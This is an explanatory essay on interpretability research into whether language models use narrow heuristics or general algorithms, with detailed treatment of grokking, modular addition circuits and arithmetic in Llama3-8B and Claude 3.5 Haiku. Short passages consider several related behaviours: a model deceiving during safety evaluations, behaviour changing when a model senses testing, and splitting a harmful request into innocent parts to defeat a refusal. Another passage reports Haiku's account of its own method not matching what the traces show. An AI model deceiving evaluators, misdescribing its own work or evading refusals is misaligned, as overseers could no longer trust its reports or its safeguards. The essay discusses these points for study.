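# Do language models compute with narrow heuristics or general algorithms? The evidence, and what it implies for refusal, deception and goals

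## What counts as a heuristic, an algorithm and evidence for either

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Engineers design its architecture and training, but they do not write the steps it uses to subtract two numbers, recall a capital city or refuse a request for malware. Training produces those steps, and researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work them out from the network's internal activity. Much of their research is about whether a model handles a task with a single procedure that works on every case or with many narrow rules that together usually give the right answer.

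Two pupils working out 226 − 68 show the difference between an algorithm and a heuristic. The first subtracts by columns, borrowing where needed, and gets 8, then 5, then 1. The second rounds the problem to 230 − 70, so the answer is near 160, and notices that 16 − 8 is 8, so it ends in 8. Only 158 fits both. A teacher who sees only the answers can't tell the pupils apart until they try a larger problem, such as 4,812,226 − 1,930,068. The column method takes longer but still works, while "near 2.9 million" and "ends in 8" leave most of the middle digits undetermined.

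Some language models roughly resemble the second pupil. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced most of four models' accuracy on short sums to a "bag of heuristics" of this kind. For safety, the important case is the longer sum, which is unlike the practice questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it.

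### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama3-8B, a small open model from 2024 that interpretability researchers often study, has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000. The prompt "226 − 68 =" therefore enters as four tokens, and the model does not receive the digits of 226 separately.

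The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and keeps one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes an attention update A and then an MLP update M, and adds both back in. (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, the layer's feed-forward block.) After n layers the stream is

hₙ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + … + Aₙ + Mₙ

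where h₀ is the starting vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point to this additivity as the property that lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for a fixed input mostly just reweights the contributions.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head compares a "query" computed at the current position with "keys" computed at the positions available to it, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and copies a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. In the subtraction prompt, a head can carry information about 226 to the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to appear.

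The MLP works on each position separately, and it helps to consider one neuron at a time. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies the stream h by a stored pattern k, adds a constant b and passes the result through a threshold-like function σ, giving an activity a = σ(k·h + b). The neuron then adds a × v to the stream, where v is a fixed vector specific to that neuron. So k determines when the neuron fires, and v determines what it promotes. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its v raises the scores of numbers in that range.

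Those scores are the logits. The model converts the final vector at the last position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. Apart from the rescaling, the conversion to logits is linear, so each component's push towards "158" adds to the others. A transformer can therefore combine many weak contributions without any special mechanism, which makes the second pupil's method a plausible candidate even before anyone examines the model's internals.

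### The tools and their weak points

The easiest tool to use is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's internal activity. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, trained probes to pick out the answer to a sum from 1,000 candidates. In Llama3-8B, the probes did well only at the final token position, from layer 16 onwards. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it, and a flexible enough probe may compute the property itself from loosely related signals. To guard against this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's.

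Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in one of its components. A researcher runs the model on "21 + 17 =", stores the activity of one layer, then runs "226 − 68 =" with the stored activity in place of that layer's own. If probability moves from 158 towards 38, the layer carries something the answer depends on. The method is limited by the choice of prompts, because it can only reveal what differs between them. If the first prompt had been "226 − 61 =", a component that registers the minus sign would have carried the same content in both runs, and the experiment would have missed it.

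Ablation removes a component's contribution, as when a researcher sets the 150-to-180 neuron to zero and checks whether the model still writes 158. But zero is an arbitrary value and, like random noise, may put the network in a state it never enters in ordinary use, so the output may break for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does. Many researchers instead substitute the component's average activity over similar prompts, or its activity on another prompt, which is patching again. Either substitution removes information that varies across the prompts and keeps information they share. Ablation can also miss a component that the model normally relies on, because removing it changes nothing if a second component does the same work.

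Once these tools have picked out a set of components, a circuit, researchers want to know how much of the behaviour it accounts for. They ablate everything outside the circuit and compute a faithfulness score. Nikankin and colleagues use

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

Here NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit. NL(c) is its value when only the circuit c is intact, NL(M) is its value for the whole model, and NL(∅) is its value when every component is set to its average. On problems that the model gets right, NL(M) is 1. If NL(∅) were 0.4 and NL(c) were 0.94 on such problems, the circuit would score (0.94 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.9.

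In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how the researcher ablates, as well as on the circuit itself. They list six choices, among them the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. No two of seven well-known earlier works had made the same six choices. Their main case is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit was originally specified as a set of connections but tested by ablating whole components, which tests a different claim. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

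Even a perfectly stable faithfulness score would not show whether a circuit uses heuristics or a general algorithm. A circuit made of several hundred narrow rules and one that subtracts by columns could both score 0.95 on three-digit problems, because faithfulness measures whether researchers have found the right parts, not how those parts would perform on other kinds of problem. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and components outside it may handle the edge cases, which are likely to include unfamiliar inputs.

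Attribution graphs are the most ambitious of the tools. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for a model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are sparse (only a few are active at once), and people can often label them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the best substitute replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the model chose the same next token about half the time, on a test that excluded tokens that were easy for the model to predict. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the substitute's errors back in and hold the attention weights fixed. The outputs then match exactly, and the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. The graph shows the strongest influences.

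For 36 + 59 in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the map shows one route that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and other routes that estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which still matched the size estimate but had the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. This explanation is only roughly right, because reversing the features for "ends in 9" produced 91 instead of the 92 it predicts.

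The substitute can match the model's output exactly on a prompt and still work differently inside. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both in the same way, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement) but became less similar over further layers. The graph also treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. For example, a model that has read "Aunt Sally" will complete a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" matched. Finally, each graph describes a single prompt, which is weak evidence for any claim about generality.

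### Memorisation, heuristics and general algorithms

*Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) defines an algorithm in the usual textbook way, as a finite set of rules for turning inputs into outputs. That definition also covers what the second pupil does, and even looking answers up in a table. The dispute over language models needs a narrower term, so from here on a general algorithm means one procedure, reused across inputs, that gives the right answer throughout a stated domain, including cases absent from training. Memorisation stores each answer separately, so known cases don't help with new ones. A heuristic responds to a limited pattern in the input and favours answers that usually fit it, without carrying out the full rule. A bag of heuristics adds up the contributions of many heuristics.

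Memorisation, heuristics and algorithms lie on a spectrum, ordered by how many cases each piece of stored knowledge covers. Take sums of two numbers below 1,000. A full table has a million entries, and losing one entry affects only one sum. The rule "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5" applies to ten thousand of those sums. It rules out nine in ten candidate answers for each, but can't determine any answer by itself. Column addition needs only a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it covers the whole table and every longer sum as well. The single-digit sums are memorised, but the method is general because it applies the carrying rule repeatedly. Finding stored facts inside a network is therefore not evidence against an algorithm.

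Nikankin and colleagues place their bag of heuristics in the middle of this range, as a combination of many memorised rules. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Enough overlapping heuristics could answer every sum below 1,000 correctly, and no test limited to those sums could then distinguish them from column addition, which is why the definition requires a stated domain. Some tasks, such as recalling people's birthplaces, have no rule to find, because one person's birthplace tells you little about an unrelated person's. A single network may also fit several descriptions equally well, in which case the label depends partly on which description we choose.

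People who call a model's methods "shallow heuristics" tend to conflate three properties that can vary independently: how many inputs a mechanism covers, how many tasks reuse it, and how many sequential steps it takes. The rule that a whole number ending in 0 is divisible by ten takes one step and is right about every such number. An adder that worked for all numbers, but only after an equals sign and never in a story about marbles, would have wide coverage and no reuse. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. They are heuristics with very wide reuse, because they serve any task in which text repeats, but the copied token is right only if the repetition continues.

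Depth alone does not prove that a model uses a general algorithm, because transformers need several steps even for some tasks that look simple. Suppose the stream at the equals sign holds separate information about two numbers, and we want a single neuron to fire exactly when they sum to 5. Before the threshold, the neuron's input is a contribution from each number plus a constant. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron fires on both of the first pair, it must also fire on at least one of the second, though neither of those sums is 5. Ameisen and colleagues use this argument to explain why the models they studied have an intermediate layer of lookup features, such as one for "6 plus 9", between the numbers and their sum. Haiku's addition thus runs through several stages, each made of narrow rules, and the researchers suggest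 calling it a "graph of heuristics" rather than a bag.

### From mechanism to behaviour on new inputs

The argument that any of this matters for safety has several premises, and each can fail separately.

More than one mechanism can produce good behaviour on a finite set of tests, so Barez and colleagues list guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the cases that require analysing mechanisms. But that analysis also uses a finite set of prompts, and applying its results to a new input means assuming that the same mechanism runs there. Sharkey and colleagues describe a related idea, that generalisation arises from shared computation, as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. The assumption is plausible when the new input is a longer sum. It is less obviously true when the input is a request in another language, or when the model has some sign that it is being tested, because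 different components may take over.

A heuristic fails when its cue points to the wrong answer. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. Here 110 cm has the larger numeral and 1.2 m has the larger unit. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. This pattern is weak evidence of a heuristic, because a model that converted the units properly but imprecisely would also make mistakes on close comparisons. The direction of the models' preferences is stronger evidence. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference in size accounted for 2% of the variation in one model's preferences, while two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which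 unit is larger, accounted for 76%. Knowing the heuristic therefore helps predict which inputs will produce errors and in which direction.

A general algorithm works only where its assumptions hold. Column subtraction assumes access to individual digits, which Llama3-8B's tokens for three-digit numbers do not directly provide. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently. Even then, a network that processed one column per layer would run out of layers on a long enough number. Similarly, a procedure that refuses any request it classifies as harmful assumes that the harm is visible in the request. Splitting the request into innocent-looking parts breaks that assumption, even though the procedure itself is unchanged.

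Whether generality is good news depends on the behaviour. In refusal it is welcome. A model that refuses on the strength of alarming words will turn away a historian of explosives and help a poisoner who writes politely, whereas one that works out what the request would lead to should hold up under new phrasings and in new languages. (If its standard of harm is wrong, it will also be wrong everywhere.)

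For deception, by contrast, a narrow heuristic is preferable to a general algorithm. A model that states falsehoods only in response to a narrow cue from its training will mislead people in a limited set of situations. A model with a general procedure, which tracks what the listener believes and selects statements to change it, could also deceive in untested settings and during safety evaluations. The general procedure might still be easier to monitor, because it may leave the same internal trace each time it runs. A single probe could then detect it, whereas unrelated lying heuristics might each need their own probe.

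## Modular addition in small networks

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 gives 2 because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b modulo P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P. Researchers have reverse-engineered small networks trained only on this task, and their work is the clearest example of finding a general algorithm in trained weights.

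### A delayed jump in accuracy

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. Each prompt has the form "a b =", with a separate token for every number from 0 to 112, so nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

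The network soon answered every training pair correctly but still did badly on the rest, as expected from memorisation. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces their setup, which trained a network on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97.

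### Addition as rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found places the numbers on a circle. Each number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores this angle as the coordinates cos wa and sin wa. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so adding the angles of two numbers adds the numbers modulo P.

Because the network holds coordinates and not angles, it has to add the angles by multiplying:

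cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate (as long as P is prime). For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so the scoring step is a weighted sum, which the output weights can compute. The products in the first two identities are harder to compute and require the attention or MLP layers.

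Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each step on the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9 degrees, two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2. The scores for all the candidates are:

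| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With a single frequency, the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. On a circle of 113 numbers they would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish reliably. But each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so when the network adds the scores across frequencies, only the right answer has a high total.

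### Evidence that the network does this

The vectors for the number tokens have appreciable size at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Nanda and colleagues also measured what the MLP supplies to the output weights, which for the cosine at k = 14 is roughly 44.6 · cos wa · cos wb − 43.6 · sin wa · sin wb. The two coefficients are nearly equal, and the identity requires them to be exactly equal.

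The researchers then found that removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits significantly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so whatever else the network was computing did slight harm. When they instead deleted the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the key sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

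This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the researchers also know which function the parts approximate, and that function has its maximum at the right answer for every pair of numbers. There are only 12,769 pairs, so they could also check them all.

### Why training ends at the general solution

A network that already gets every training pair right can improve little on the training data, so something else must favour the general solution. Nanda and colleagues point to weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

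Once they knew the key frequencies, they could track how the circuit formed during training. The network memorised the training pairs in about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to rely on the key frequencies for those pairs, but its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat, so test accuracy alone would not have shown most of the learning. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

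Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why the penalty favours the general circuit in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A memorising circuit has to store each additional training pair, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The general circuit doesn't, because it already gives the right answer for new pairs. To check this, the researchers compared networks that had generalised with networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised. As predicted, only the memorising networks needed larger weights for larger training sets.

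There should therefore be a critical training set size below which memorising the pairs takes smaller weights than the general algorithm does. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the algorithm and continued training it on a small subset of the pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs fell to near zero, and the training set size at which this "ungrokking" occurred did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The algorithm still fit the smaller training set, but memorising could now fit it with smaller weights. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 new runs ended with middling accuracy, apparently because the two circuits needed weights of similar size.

 

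Other researchers have seen grokking without any weight decay, which Varma and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their account. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that, without regularisation, a rounding failure in the step from logits to probabilities can prevent grokking. Weight decay may therefore help partly by preventing this failure.

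It is also unclear how much of the algorithm exists before the jump. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that heavy label noise had kept from generalising. They scored 0.40%, but idealised networks built from the angles in their weights scored 95.8%. The idealisation supplies some of the structure, but the angles must already have been roughly right. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why training finds sines and cosines at all, using the statistics of the training data.

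The sharp jump depends on there being no circuits between the inefficient kind that the network learns quickly and the efficient kind that it learns slowly. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits with widely varying learning speeds and efficiencies. The arithmetic heuristics in language models, which persist through training, look like circuits between those two extremes.

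### The Clock, the Pizza and a common template

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation algorithm the Clock and showed that similar networks can arrive at something else. They trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some of them fixed the attention weights so that the network could only average the vectors for a and b. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies on the line halfway between their angles, so its direction still reveals the sum. Reading that direction takes absolute values, which an MLP computes easily, and no multiplication of the inputs. The score for a candidate becomes

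|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

This method is called the Pizza because the midpoints fall into slices inside the circle. Its first factor is a weakness because when a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. With only one circle left in its number vectors, a Pizza network scored 32.8% and failed completely at particular values of a − b. It scored 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

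A single Pizza circle is thus closer to a heuristic than to an algorithm, since it works on many pairs and fails on a predictable set. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for single neurons. In the paper's two-layer networks, each neuron contributes a signal for the right answer plus noise that depends on the neuron's phase, its starting angle on the circle. The phases are spread evenly, so most of the noise cancels. In the idealised case, this leaves a peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. The paper compares this process to a majority vote. The network adds up many contributions, as a bag of heuristics would, but the cancellation follows from the symmetry of the phases and works for every pair. Finding that a model adds up many weak contributions therefore does not show that it lacks a general algorithm.

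*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the variants are all versions of one algorithm. The paper models this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and the combination of frequencies picks out one. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this held for Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs.

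Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They found that supposed Clocks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, also average in the first layer, as the Pizza does. They conclude that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. If they are right, the cosine formula still describes the output well, but the MLP performs the computation that earlier accounts attributed to attention.

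The common template convincingly, if loosely, describes what these networks share. On three circles, Zhong and colleagues' Clock network kept 100% accuracy while their Pizza network fell to 91.4%, a difference that could not have been predicted from the template alone. They also found that only about a third of their one-layer transformers had number vectors that passed a strict test for circularity, and they left most of the others unexplained.

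### The same mechanism inside larger tasks

A general algorithm should be reusable. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, tested this by training a two-layer transformer on problems such as "b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", modulo 59. They withheld about 30% of the number pairs in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The model scored 99.4% on a test set of withheld pairs. Its attention layers look up the value of each variable and pass it to the same MLP that adds plain numbers. That MLP shows the familiar sine and cosine pattern. The addition circuit got 99.94% of all pairs right when run in isolation. The detailed analysis covers a single training run.

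*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric products in an image generator. The generator receives pictures of two letters that stand for numbers and draws the letter for their sum modulo 23. Whenever the researchers withheld a + b from training, they also withheld b + a. This matters because He and colleagues found that a network that has only memorised its training pairs also answers correctly when the two numbers in a pair are swapped.

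Even in modular addition, a model may not reuse the same representations for the same numbers. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained one transformer to add modulo 113 in two "languages" with separate tokens for the same numbers. It learned to add in both, but its internal vectors for the same answer in the two languages were unrelated (an average cosine similarity of 0.015). Addition alone does not determine which number is which, because multiplying every number in one language by the same non-zero constant leaves all the sums correct. When the model also had to pick the larger of two numbers, which does fix their identities, the similarity rose to 0.843.

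The firmest limit is the domain, which is finite and closed. "General" here means correct on pairs left out of training, made up of numbers the network had already seen. Nobody can test such a network on longer numbers, because it has no tokens for them. Ordinary addition has no largest number, and a model that handled it with a single set of 113 positions would answer 7 to 100 + 20. Large language models represent numbers partly on circles, but they vary in how much they rely on them. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) recovered 84% of the effect of swapping one answer for another through circular directions in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

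## Arithmetic in language models, neuron by neuron

A network trained only on modular addition can devote all its weights to one algorithm. A language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums appear in the text it is trained to predict, so it may learn a different method. Nikankin and colleagues looked for that method in four models with no extra arithmetic training: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems of the bare form "226 − 68 =", with whole numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in a single token.

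Llama3-8B, the researchers' main case, gets 97% of the additions and 96% of the subtractions right. The older models do much worse, with Pythia-6.9B at 30% and 4% and GPT-J at 23% and 9%. The researchers found similar mechanisms in all four models they studied, but they looked for them only on problems that each model answers correctly.

### From "226 − 68 =" to 158

Nikankin and colleagues worked out how information moves through Llama3-8B by patching one component at a time. The first MLP treats each number separately and adds facts about it. One of its neurons fires on numbers near 17 or 170, another on numbers above 100, and another on numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, one from the first number, one from the second and one from the minus sign. Cutting these three positions off from everything before them did not hurt performance,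 so in 226 − 68 the two numbers reach the equals sign without having interacted. The subtraction has to happen there, and the MLPs from layer 16 onwards perform most of it.

The circuit consists of the MLPs and a few attention heads (six each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication). Its faithfulness averages 0.96. Most of its neurons are unnecessary, since the circuit still gave the right answers when the researchers kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the rest with their average activity. This leaves 3,200 neurons for each operation. Subtraction uses many neurons that addition does not, so the researchers treat each operation as a separate circuit.

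### Sorting the neurons

To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had a clear pattern, such as a diagonal band where the result falls within a certain range. They used these plots to list types of heuristics by hand.

| Type | The neuron fires when | A rule that fits 226 − 68 = 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies in an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
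| Modulo | a number leaves a given remainder | the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | a number's digits match a template | the result has 1 in the hundreds place and 8 in the units place |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | none |
| Multi-result (division only) | the answer belongs to a small set, such as 4, 5 and 7 | none |

Some heuristics act directly on the answer, like the neuron for results between 150 and 180. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often only supply information that later layers use.

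A program then compared every neuron with every rule. If a rule covered 10,000 problems, the program took the 10,000 problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many the rule covered. For direct heuristics, it ranked the problems by the neuron's activity multiplied by its effect on the correct answer. The researchers counted a neuron as implementing a rule if the overlap was at least 60%, a threshold they chose by estimating the rate of false matches by eye. On this test, 91% of the top neurons implemented at least one heuristic.

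The 60% threshold is much easier to reach for some rules than for others. "The first number is even" covers about half of all problems, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that rule by about 50%. Each neuron can also reach the threshold in many ways, since there are 83 remainder rules for each of the two numbers and 83 more for the result. The 91% figure therefore shows that the categories describe the neurons fairly well, but not that each neuron follows its rule closely.

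Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imposing human categories on the model. In the modular addition networks, for example, most neurons follow a wave that rises and falls as the numbers go round a circle. If the circle had ten positions, such a neuron could be mistaken for a last-digit heuristic, even though it was part of a general algorithm. Language models also represent numbers partly on circles, so the heuristic labels alone cannot rule out a similar algorithm.

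### Knockouts, wrong answers and training

If a bag of heuristics produces the answers, removing one heuristic should mainly hurt the problems it covers. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set its neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on the others. They say the damage was only partial because many neurons miss some of the problems their heuristic covers, and because several other heuristics also support each answer.

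In their second experiment, they instead chose which neurons to remove based on the problem. For 226 − 68, for example, they listed the heuristics that fit 226, 68 or the answer, 158, and removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. As a comparison, they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not fit. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons from the heuristics that fit the problem.

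So the labels predict which neurons matter for which problem, but they don't show how the neurons work together. The list for 226 − 68 includes neurons that promote numbers near 158 and numbers ending in 8. Removing those neurons would lower the score of 158 whether a loose collection of rules or a single well-organised procedure had activated them.

A model could get a problem wrong because it has too few heuristics for it or because those heuristics contribute too weakly to the right answer. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly stronger on the problems the model got right, but this difference explains little because it doesn't let us predict which problems the model will get wrong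 or what it will answer instead.

Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, as the general circuit replaced memorised answers in the modular addition networks. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would last until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version examined, so Nikankin and colleagues consider a separate algorithm unlikely.

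This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Pythia-6.9B still fails 96% of the subtractions at the end of training. A model that becomes good at arithmetic could develop differently during training.

### Tracing 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing features instead of neurons. In their trace of 36 + 59, one path gives the last digit, 5, while the paths for approximate size lead to a feature for sums near 92, and the two results combine to give 95.

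This method needs no carrying. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only has to narrow the sum to a range of ten numbers. Two imprecise paths can therefore give an exact answer every time, provided that the estimate stays that accurate, which gets harder as the numbers get longer.

Interventions showed that the paths are largely separate. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened but the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, so the model answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features of the two numbers weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. Reversing the lookup feature for "6 plus 9" spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it had lost the last digit but kept the estimate.

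Ameisen and colleagues also examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, because a single sum is little evidence of how the model adds in general. They selected the features that are active on at least ten of these sums and read the connections between them from the substitute model's weights. Most of the connections made sense. Features for one number feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum. Almost no feature represented the complete answer before the last few layers.

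The lookup feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The rule computes something narrow, but the model uses it in many contexts.

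When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It had no such guide for doing sums in a single pass, and it learned a different method in training. The tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it can't rule out carrying. But the features that drive the answer don't match the model's description, and an auditor relying on that description would have expected the method to work on sums of any length.

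### Why a sum takes more than one step

Haiku looks up "6 plus 9" before it reaches "ends in 5" because of the limit that sums of 5 have already illustrated. Ameisen and colleagues call it the parallelogram constraint, and it holds for any total. Before the threshold, a simple neuron's input from two numbers a and b consists of their separate contributions, p(a) and q(b), and a constant:

f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c

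Now take two sums, x + y and z + w, and exchange their second numbers to get x + w and z + y. The same four contributions appear before and after the exchange, so

f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)

If the neuron fires on both original sums, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the neuron also fires on at least one of the new sums.

Suppose the two original sums have the same total s, and x and z are different. The new sums are s + (x − z) and s − (x − z), neither of which equals s. A neuron that fires for every pair with the total s must therefore also fire for some pairs with a different total.

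Lookup features avoid this problem. If a neuron fires when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, then swapping the second numbers of two such pairs gives two more pairs that make it fire. A later layer can combine several lookup features into one for sums that end in 5.

The constraint also applies to the bag of heuristics. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 fires on 226 − 68 = 158 and should fire on 300 − 130 = 170. Swapping the second numbers gives 226 − 130 = 96 and 300 − 68 = 232, which are both far outside the range, so the neuron should not fire on either. A neuron of the simple kind could follow this pattern only if earlier layers had already combined the two numbers. The heuristics would then build on one another rather than simply adding up.

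Each of Llama 3's neurons, however, multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a threshold-like function, so it avoids the constraint on simpler neurons. For example, such a neuron can fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Its first weighted sum could be 1 for 1 + 3 and 0 for 2 + 4, its second could be 0 for 1 + 3 and 1 for 2 + 4, and both could be ½ for the pairs that sum to 5. The product is then positive for those pairs and zero for the others. The features in Ameisen and colleagues' substitute model have plain thresholds, so a trace of a model with neurons like Llama 3's could show a lookup stage that the model doesn't use.

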